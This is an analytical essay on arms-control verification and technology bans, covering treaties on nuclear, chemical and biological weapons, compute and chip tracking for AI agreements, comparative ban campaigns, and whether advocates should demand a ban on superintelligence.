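How sure the parties must be of detecting cheating depends on how quickly a cheater could arm and how much it would gain. This can be a reason against a total ban. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any.

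If inspections gave away no other secrets, however, the model implies that rivals could ban even a decisive weapon, because they could make inspections as thorough as they liked. This differs from what campaigners usually hear, which is that states will never give up a powerful weapon. But the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that both governments would rather save the cost of arming than gamble on winning the race.

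### A deal that worked and one that could not

The United States and the Soviet Union found a workable level of inspection for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

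Negotiators then agreed that inspectors would monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military secrets, which made them less concerned about what inspectors might see. The two sides signed.

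In Iraq, no level of inspection could have satisfied the United States without endangering Saddam Hussein. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War of 1991, but it had previously hidden so much that only very intrusive inspections would reassure Washington. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so such inspections would have helped to kill or depose him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as proof that it had something to hide.

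Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this tradeoff. That is too confident, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever weapons he had. Their evidence also comes largely from what officials said at the time, and an official who dislikes a treaty can always cite secrets as the reason, as the Soviet generals apparently did.

### Telling uses apart, and what else inspectors would see

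Whether a workable level of inspection exists depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes 24 military technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely to reach the required assurance when uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection exposes more of a country's armed forces and economy when the technology is widely used in both.

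| | Few uses | Used throughout military and civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits agreed | Warships and aircraft: limits agreed, relying on spies or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since the 1970s: hardly any agreements |

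A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nobody can verify its purpose from satellite images. But an inspector inside the plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments have accepted such visits.

Spacecraft fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where both variables make an agreement harder to reach. By the 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to rely on satellites for many purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

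A much broader ban can solve the verification problem. Between the world wars, governments could not limit military vehicles and aircraft because factories could switch quickly from civilian models to military ones. Coe and Vaynman note that governments could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, which spies could have verified without inspectors. No government would have accepted such a ban. Campaigners face a milder version of this choice whenever the narrow ban they want is impossible to verify and the broad one would take away something people value.

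### Poison gas and germs

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a rough test of the theory. Both kinds of weapon are closely related to civilian technologies, but only the chemical treaty has inspections.

Armies gave poison gas to a few specialized units, so inspectors looking for it would learn little about other weapons. But the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. The theory would therefore predict inspections, with companies resisting the loss of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe find that companies did press for limits on the inspectors. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories and let inspectors visit them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though the host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty.

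By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. This did not rule out undeclared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over chemicals for destruction, but its air force later used gas.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Germs are microscopic, and a laboratory that grows them for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

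The Soviet Union helped launch this treaty and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992. Members later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and would endanger military and business secrets. This is almost exactly the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe.

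Vaynman and Volpe count the biological weapons treaty as support for their theory because its verification was so poor. This is a little generous to the theory, since they place biotechnology in their "dead zone," where they expect no agreement, and states signed a treaty anyway. The United States had already renounced germ weapons on its own in 1969, so it gave up nothing by signing. States will apparently sign an unverifiable ban on a weapon they have decided to do without, but the ban fails to restrain a member that still wants the weapon.

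Politics may also explain part of what looks like an effect of technology in this comparison. Governments finished the biological treaty during the Cold War and the chemical one after it, when Moscow had become much more willing to admit inspectors. Even if inspections had been allowed, they might not have exposed Biopreparat, because it also did real civilian work.

### Autonomy as a software setting

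A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would be hard for inspectors to verify because, according to the essay in Communications of the ACM, an army could add the software after an inspection. Scharre and Lamberth add that an army could update many weapons this way far more easily than it could build more missiles.

One suggestion is to restrict features that outsiders can observe. Cold War treaties did this by limiting whole classes of missiles instead of trying to establish which ones carried nuclear warheads. Similarly, governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, but armies would then lose the piloted drones they now rely on. Governments could instead make rules for behaviour, such as how an unmanned ship must act near other ships. Inspectors would not have to search for hidden code, but rivals would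 discover a violation only after it had happened.

### Counting chips

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to land in the dead zone, because its uses are hard to tell apart and it will spread through every army and industry. Training the most capable models is a partial exception, because it takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and inspectors can count them.

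*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that several proposals treat advanced chips like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison reply that AI is digital and hard to detect. That is true of a finished model, which is a file anybody can copy, but the chips that trained it are physical objects from very few factories. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

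*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into tracking new chips from the factory, watching known data centres and finding hidden ones. Some methods for the first two jobs are much closer to ready than others. The table draws on ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

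| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | People check serial numbers and test machines | Usable now, but slow and intrusive |
| Power monitoring | Meters reveal heavy, continuous electricity use | Usable now, but can't identify the work |
| Location checks | Trusted servers time a chip's replies | Possible within about a year |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs years of development |
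| Proof of training | Developers save snapshots of a model, and inspectors rerun parts of its training | Needs more research |

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a server's coded message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,500 kilometres of that server. Ansari cites one estimate that a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is less useful while chips are switched off in warehouses.

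Even on-site inspections can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro for smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors check these on arrival and make sure the machines run.

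It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Developers use the same chips to train a new model and to run an old one, and close inspection could expose designs worth billions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously measure power, heat and network traffic, much of it from outside the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by opening randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Like the missile-factory sensor, both proposals are meant to answer one question while revealing little else.

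Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy in data centres whose owners were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it on an owner trying to disguise the work. A ban on large clusters would be much easier to verify than a rule about what they may compute, but it would also forbid many harmless uses.

### Hidden data centres and shrinking needs

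The search for hidden data centres is the weakest part of these schemes. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one small test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If the owner is hiding the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

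An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, more than three times the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same abilities to a tenth, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and satellites would not pick out the building that housed them.

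Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a model. Developers can also reduce it by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each problem. They can also spread training across many sites. Startups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognize. A developer who rents computing can split a job among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole. The largest models Ansari reports being trained across continents had about 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier, and it is unclear whether the method can catch up.

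These trends weaken chip tracking less, because inspectors who follow a chip from the factory don't have to find the building it ends up in. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. But a new register would miss chips that companies had already sold. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, but a government that wanted to cheat could start by acquiring some of them.

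Delay makes verification harder. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Meanwhile, developers will keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors who watch only declared chips can't stop this, because researchers could develop better algorithms in a secret data centre and use them to train a model there.

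## Which features went with success across the cases

Verification is one of several conditions that might decide whether a ban succeeds. Scholars have compared many attempts at arms control to find out which ones matter.

### Two lists of conditions

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) compared nine attempts to ban a weapon or a way of fighting, from the crossbow to the blinding laser. She counted a ban as successful if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use. Eight qualities seemed to make success more likely, though she had doubts about most of them.

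| Quality | Crootof's exception or doubt |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes unnecessary suffering | Campaigners claim this about nearly every weapon |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | So are nuclear weapons, by wide agreement, and the states that have them keep them |
| It is ineffective | Chemical weapons are useful, yet the ban on them works fairly well |
| Armies can reach the same goal by other means | None given |
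| The ban is clear and narrow | With autonomous weapons, outsiders may be unable to see a violation of even a clear rule |
| Earlier rules cover the same or a similar weapon | The ban on bombing from balloons did not survive the aeroplane |
| The public is concerned and campaigners are active | Decades of campaigning have not removed nuclear weapons |
| Enough states commit themselves | The states that make or use the weapon may not be among them |

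Crootof did not weight the eight qualities and describes the list as incomplete, but she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. That is true almost by definition, since a treaty exists only if states commit to it, so it does little to help predict which campaigns will win.

In 2015 she judged that only one of the eight, active campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his own criteria and also thought a specific treaty unlikely soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. Both forecasts have held for a decade, but they were fairly safe because most weapons never become the subject of a treaty.

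Scharre and Lamberth group their conditions into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and by "horrible" they mean that it injures soldiers cruelly, endangers civilians, or upsets the political or military order. A limit is feasible if states can agree on a clear line, obey it, and see whether others obey it, and if not too many states need to join.

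Comparing nuclear and chemical weapons shows how desirability affects whether states accept a ban. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but they are so powerful that states with them won't give them up. Poison gas is useful too, since even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Most states have still renounced it because the extra suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh that advantage.

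The 1936 rule that submarines must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship is an example of a limit that wasn't feasible. Submarines depend on stealth and, as Crootof points out, have no room for extra people, so a captain could seldom follow the rule and still attack.

### Where the lists agree and conflict

Scharre and Lamberth read both Crootof and Watts as agreeing with them that a weapon's effectiveness matters most. Crootof and Watts also both favour clear rules, and both list earlier rules as making later ones easier to win.

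Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's horribleness can decide whether it is banned when its military value is modest. But Crootof thinks the claim that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering does little by itself to secure a ban, although injuries that shock the public may help a campaign indirectly. The laser ban fits either view, because the injury was shocking and militaries could do without the weapon.

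The sources disagree more sharply about scope. Crootof favours narrow bans. She suggests that more states might have ratified the 1907 declaration on bombing from balloons if it had not also covered "other new methods", and that the United States might have joined the landmine treaty if other members had allowed exceptions. Scharre and Lamberth, however, suggest that states might have controlled aircraft and submarines if they had banned them entirely instead of regulating how militaries used them.

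Neither suggestion about these older weapons is convincing. The 1899 declaration on balloons contained the same broad words as the 1907 one, and by Crootof's own account 24 states ratified it, including France, Germany and Italy. Britain did propose a total ban on submarines, in 1899 and again after the First World War, and failed both times. How much states wanted the weapon seems to have mattered more in these cases than the breadth of the rule.

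The general advice on each side is easier to reconcile, because a ban can cover a narrow category and still be absolute within it, as the landmine treaty is for mines that a person sets off. Scharre and Lamberth rate 44 past measures in an appendix, and their ratings give some support to absolute rules. Of the three measures they class as regulating a weapon's use in war, two failed and one had mixed success. Limits on numbers did better when only two rivals had to agree. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles had complicated rules but worked for years, partly because they applied in peacetime, when neither side faced the pressure of war.

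### The five campaigns compared

The table rates the five campaigns on six features and on the four measures of success. The ratings are judgements, and someone who weighed the evidence differently could change several of them. The cloning column covers the treaty proposed at the United Nations, and the facial recognition column covers the American city bans.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Human cloning | Facial recognition |
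|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent harm | High | High | Disputed | High while cloning is unsafe, disputed after that | High for live scanning, low for other uses |
| Usefulness | Low to moderate | Moderate | High | Low for making babies, perhaps high for research | High for police |
| Definability | Fairly good, by purpose | Good | Poor | Good, at implantation | Fair, but caught phones by mistake |
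| Verifiability | Good for use, poor for stockpiles | Fairly good | Poor | Poor inside laboratories | Poor without police records |
| Coalition | Broad, and finally included the United States | Broad, without several major powers | About 100 states, without Russia or the United States | Nearly universal on babies, split on research | Local majorities |
| Scope demanded | Narrow | Total, for one kind of mine | Total at first, now partial | Disputed | Total, for city departments |
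| Adopted? | Yes | Yes | No | No UN treaty, but a European protocol and many national laws | Yes, in some cities |
| Key actors joined? | Yes | Some | No treaty to join | No UN treaty to join | City police had no choice |
| Complied? | No known violations | Mostly | No rule yet | No confirmed births | Partly |
| Lasted? | Yes, since 1995 | Mostly, but five members left | No rule yet | Untested while cloning is unsafe | Some cities loosened their bans |

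None of the first five features separates the bans that passed from those that did not. Reproductive cloning had few defenders and a fairly clear definition, but the United Nations never agreed on a treaty against it. Facial recognition was useful and hard to monitor, but several cities banned it. Scope comes closest, since the people voting on lasers, landmines and facial recognition agreed on what to ban. But getting enough voters to agree on the text is nearly the same as passing the ban.

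Adopting a ban seems to require that those who want the technology lose interest, stay outside the agreement or lose a vote. Senior American officers hardly wanted blinding lasers. Russia, China and the United States wanted landmines and stayed out of the treaty banning them. City councils could vote for a ban even if their police wanted the technology. By contrast, opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can block one in the CCW, and at the United Nations the governments that wanted to protect cloning research voted to postpone the subject.

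A technology's usefulness does more to explain what happened after a ban passed. Armies have had little reason to break the ban on blinding lasers. Most members of the landmine treaty have kept to it, but the five that left were near Russia and felt threatened by it. Police still wanted facial recognition after it was banned, and some got around the bans while others waited for a council to loosen them.

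A city ban is also a harder test of compliance than a treaty, because states choose whether to join a treaty, while police officers in San Francisco had no such choice about the ban. The weapons treaties may therefore have a better record partly because of which states joined them.

Several successes lacked a feature often treated as essential. The laser protocol has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty led to the destruction of millions of mines even though the largest military powers did not join. Chemical weapons were banned despite having real military value. Some restraint didn't need a treaty. During the First World War, as Scharre and Lamberth recount, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one. The United States and the Soviet Union also held back from deploying neutron bombs, nuclear weapons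 that kill mainly by radiation, without any written agreement.

Experts don't always agree on which bans were successes. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as successful on the battlefield. The Hoover Institution essay treats the same ban as an example of how fragile the laws of war are when enforcement is weak, and credits the ban on chemical weapons to strong institutions and a taboo. With so few cases, changing the rating of one can change the apparent pattern.

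### Technologies with large commercial value

Governments that give up a weapon lose a military advantage, but usually nobody loses much money. Civilian technologies show whether restraint is possible when companies or the public could gain a great deal.

AI Impacts finds examples by brainstorming, asking people and reading. Its researchers choose a promising case of restraint and answer a set list of questions about it. By 2023 they had completed three studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other plausible cases that the group had not investigated, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops.

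The geoengineering study is about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimated that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Formal bans played little part in holding it back. Until 2006 a taboo among scientists kept publications to one or two papers a year. It broke when a prominent journal editor wrote about the subject, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Environmental groups and most climate scientists still opposed outdoor experiments, and the two that researchers had attempted since 2010 did not go ahead. Governments then cited the lack of experiments as a reason not to use the technology.

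Heninger's study of nuclear power, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is more useful for comparison because countries treated the same technology differently. France got 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed every plant by 1990. Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The United States never banned it, but increasingly strict safety rules helped make new plants too expensive. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

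Heninger's estimate of what this cost Americans is easy to reproduce. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Under different rules, he supposes, nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of the supply, the saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent up to about 20,000 deaths a year. But the financial saving nearly disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas instead of coal, so the size of the temptation depends heavily on which fuel it replaces.

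The nuclear case also shows that how harmful the public thinks a technology is can differ greatly from its measured harm. On the figures Heninger uses, coal kills roughly 800 times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power. But a nuclear accident is a single dramatic event, and accidents set off the decisions in Italy and Germany.

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that wider use of such trials for COVID-19 could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives. It attributes their rarity partly to the incentives of ethics boards, whose members are blamed when a trial goes wrong and get little credit when one goes well. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger writes that regulators have pushed challenge trials into "almost non-existence". That is a little strong, since researchers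 around the world ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018. There is also an intense and polarised argument about what such trials could contribute, as Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) describe in *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development*.

Rick Korzekwa summarized the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and warned that the writing was somewhat more confident than the beliefs behind it. Korzekwa's biggest doubt was about who could collect the benefits. A cooler planet would be worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but no company could charge humanity for it. If no particular person or company stood to gain much, holding back did not require resisting much temptation.

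Germany's nuclear phase-out partly answers this doubt, because energy companies did stand to gain from keeping their plants open. A 2010 law had extended the plants' lives, which would have brought the companies about €73 billion in extra profits, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023). Germany reversed that decision the next year and closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023, even though energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

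### Protest and genetically modified crops

Harrison examined six areas in which protest might have restrained a technology: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Harrison estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome. An estimate of 40 percentage points could mean, for example, that an outcome had an 80 percent chance with protests and would have had a 40 percent chance without them.

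| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard-led geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

These figures are guesses. Harrison calls them confidence intervals, but they don't come from a statistical calculation, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Sweden without the protests. Most of the cases received only two to four hours of research. Harrison also discloses having taken part in protests against AI.

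The study of genetically modified crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered, rests on much more work, including 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. Europeans paid little attention to these crops until 1996. Over the next three years opposition grew quickly, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets took foods containing the ingredients off their shelves. By 1999 the EU had a de facto moratorium on new approvals. Harrison reports that European farmers now grow only one such crop and account for 0.05 percent of the world's total.

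The campaign against genetically modified crops won without any disaster caused by the crops. The triggers were an outbreak of mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Protesters talked more about injustice than risk, and they had a villain in the seed company Monsanto. Their coalition included farmers, consumer groups and religious organizations.

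Unlike geoengineering, genetically modified crops promised large profits to particular companies, so those companies had a reason to fight for them, and did. But the crops offered European shoppers very little, since shoppers could keep buying ordinary food at almost the same price. This fits Crootof's condition that people give up a technology more readily if they have another way to get what they want. The political setting must have mattered too, because American farmers had access to the same seeds and planted them on a huge scale. In Europe, national governments could act on their own, and some included Green parties.

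CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, fit the same condition. Harrison notes that DuPont, a leading producer, came to support international limits when it saw it could profit from selling substitutes. Protesters had helped win the first national bans, but Harrison thinks they did much less to strengthen the later treaty, and estimates their effect at only 1 to 10 points.

### Few cases, chosen because they are famous

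Five campaigns are too few to show which of six features matter. Even if each feature is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and five campaigns can cover at most five of them.

Coincidences are also likely. Suppose someone assigned the six features to the five campaigns by tossing a coin. Any one feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of being present in exactly the bans that passed and absent from the others. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is

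1 − (31/32)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 17 percent.

If a perfect match in the opposite direction also counts as a finding, the chance rises to about 32 percent. Trying more features, or redefining one until it fits, raises it further.

The features tend to occur together. A weapon that armies don't need is likely to attract a broad coalition, because governments give up little by joining. Autonomous weapons are useful, hard to define, hard to verify and opposed by major powers, so we can't tell which of these has held back the campaign against them. Hindsight can also bias the ratings, because it is easy to call a weapon dispensable once armies have gone thirty years without it.

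The way the cases were selected is a further problem. Scharre and Lamberth rate about 30 of their 44 measures as at least partly successful, yet they also write that arms control is the exception among states. Both can be true because their list mostly contains measures that states put into effect. Only one entry, on banning submarines, covers a proposal that states never adopted. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people resisted, and Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked. Neither method can show how often similar technologies went ahead or how often similar protests failed.

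Some conclusions don't require a representative sample. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a feature is necessary, however the researcher chose it. The laser protocol shows that a ban can hold without inspectors, and Germany's phase-out shows that a government can give up a technology worth billions. The failed cloning treaty shows that near-universal disapproval of one use is not enough to secure a treaty banning it. These conclusions are modest and depend on the facts of each case being right.

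Comparisons within a single case are also more informative than comparisons between cases. France and Italy differ in many ways, but they faced the same nuclear technology, so its usefulness alone can't explain why only Italy gave it up. The landmine treaty allows a comparison over time. Between 2021 and 2025 its text stayed the same while the danger from Russia grew, and five members left. This is better evidence than any column of ratings that bans weaken when members feel they need the weapon, though Norway's decision to stay shows that this need does not always make a member leave.

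The evidence does not support estimating a campaign's chance of success by counting how many conditions it meets on either list. Nobody knows how much weight each condition should get, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A campaign that met six of Crootof's eight conditions could easily do worse than one that met three.

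## Demanding a ban as a strategy for advocates

Nobody can score a campaign against a checklist, but advocates still have to decide what to ask for. In debating whether to demand a ban, they often confuse whether a ban would be good, whether anyone can win one, and whether demanding one would help even if the campaign lost.

The answers can differ. A pacifist may think that abolishing all weapons would be wonderful, that no government will ever agree to it, and that asking is a waste of time. A union may open pay talks by asking for 15 percent while expecting to get 5, and the higher demand may help it get 5.

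### A simple comparison

The value of making a demand is roughly

pV + (1 − p)F,

where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of the rule won, and F is the value of what a failed campaign leaves behind. V should already allow for people who break the rule and for the chance that a later government repeals it. F covers everything from a weaker rule that legislators offer as a compromise to a public that has at least heard of the problem. It can be negative if the campaign spoils something that others could have won.

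The numbers in this table are invented.

| Demand | p | V | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 10 + 7.2 = 17.2 |
| Regulation | 0.4 | 30 | 2 | 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 |
| Ban, if failure leaves little behind | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 |

In the top row, the ban scores higher than regulation even though it will probably fail. About two-fifths of the ban's score comes from F, the value of what a failed campaign leaves behind. The two demands tie when F for the ban is about 3.6, and if it is only 2, regulation is the better demand.

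The chance of winning, p, matters just as much. With F at 8, regulation scores higher than the ban once p drops below about 6 percent. No one can reliably tell a 10 percent chance from a 5 percent chance in politics, so advocates shouldn't trust the totals. The formula is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about.

Someone who thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone might value regulation that still lets companies build it at 5 instead of 30. Regulation then scores 3.2, and demanding a ban scores much higher even if a failed campaign leaves nothing. Someone who expects the same technology to cure most diseases may give the ban a negative V, so a better chance of winning makes the demand worse. Evidence about campaigning can't settle their disagreement about whether the ban would be good.

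### Whether a radical demand helps moderate groups

Several groups usually campaign on an issue at once, and one group's demand can change another's chance of winning. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. The radical flank might help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He concluded that radicals had helped the moderates (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). History of this kind is weak evidence about causes, though, since radicals may turn to extreme methods because moderates are already winning support.

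Experiments avoid this problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The experiments varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately. In the climate experiment, its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars. Its goal was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year.

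Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, from an average of 69.31 when the first group marched to 73.15 when it threw stones. In both this experiment and the one on animal rights, the gain was real but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual answers vary).

A radical agenda had almost no effect on support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, it changed their average support by about half a point, which could easily be chance. But the agenda badly hurt support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food rather than improve farms. Radical tactics reduced its support by only half as much.

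Most advocates of a ban have a radical agenda but use moderate tactics, such as writing reports and meeting legislators. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that these advocates would lose support themselves without gaining much for anyone else. However, other survey experiments on American voters found that an extreme policy proposal can raise support for milder ones on the same side by making them look more centrist. The evidence on radical demands, as opposed to radical tactics, is thin and mixed.

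There is more evidence on tactics, but it is no more settled. Social Change Lab, a British research group, had pollsters question the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The results later appeared in a journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. The study has an advantage over a laboratory test because the protest was real, but it had no comparable group of people who had missed the protest.

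The largest experiment suggests the opposite. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it more. They did not increase support for a moderate group.

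Smaller studies fall in between:

- *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments. In the British one, with 485 participants, a radical flank raised support for moderates. In the American one, with 455, it lowered support for the radicals.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics put people off the activists, with no sign of harm to the wider cause.
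- Joly found in a survey experiment that people disliked protests that blocked things but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.
- *They’re going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderates gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals.

The Austrian result is awkward for a movement whose groups coordinate privately, because the moderates gain by criticising their allies in public, and some of those allies will mind.

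All these studies measured public opinion rather than how legislators respond when asked for a ban, and asking legislators is closer to what most AI advocates do. The same demand may also look extreme to one audience and ordinary to another. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports an American poll which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, so a ban on superintelligence may seem far more radical to ministers than to their voters. For now, an advocate who gives F a high value because they expect a ban demand to "shift the debate" is mostly guessing.

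### What a failed demand can cost

Advocates who demand too much can lose access to the people they need. A legislator who thinks a proposal is absurd may not agree to a second meeting, even about something modest. A reply in *tlevin's Shortform*, an online discussion of AI policy, argues that advocates worry too much about how radical their request is and should start from what a particular listener might find helpful. The reply adds that it is silly to keep talking about a policy to someone who has made clear they will never support it. This is sensible advice for a single meeting, but it doesn't tell a campaign what to put on its website, which every listener can read.

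A broad demand can also turn allies into opponents. Supporters of cloning research also wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but when a total ban threatened the research, they voted to postpone the whole subject.

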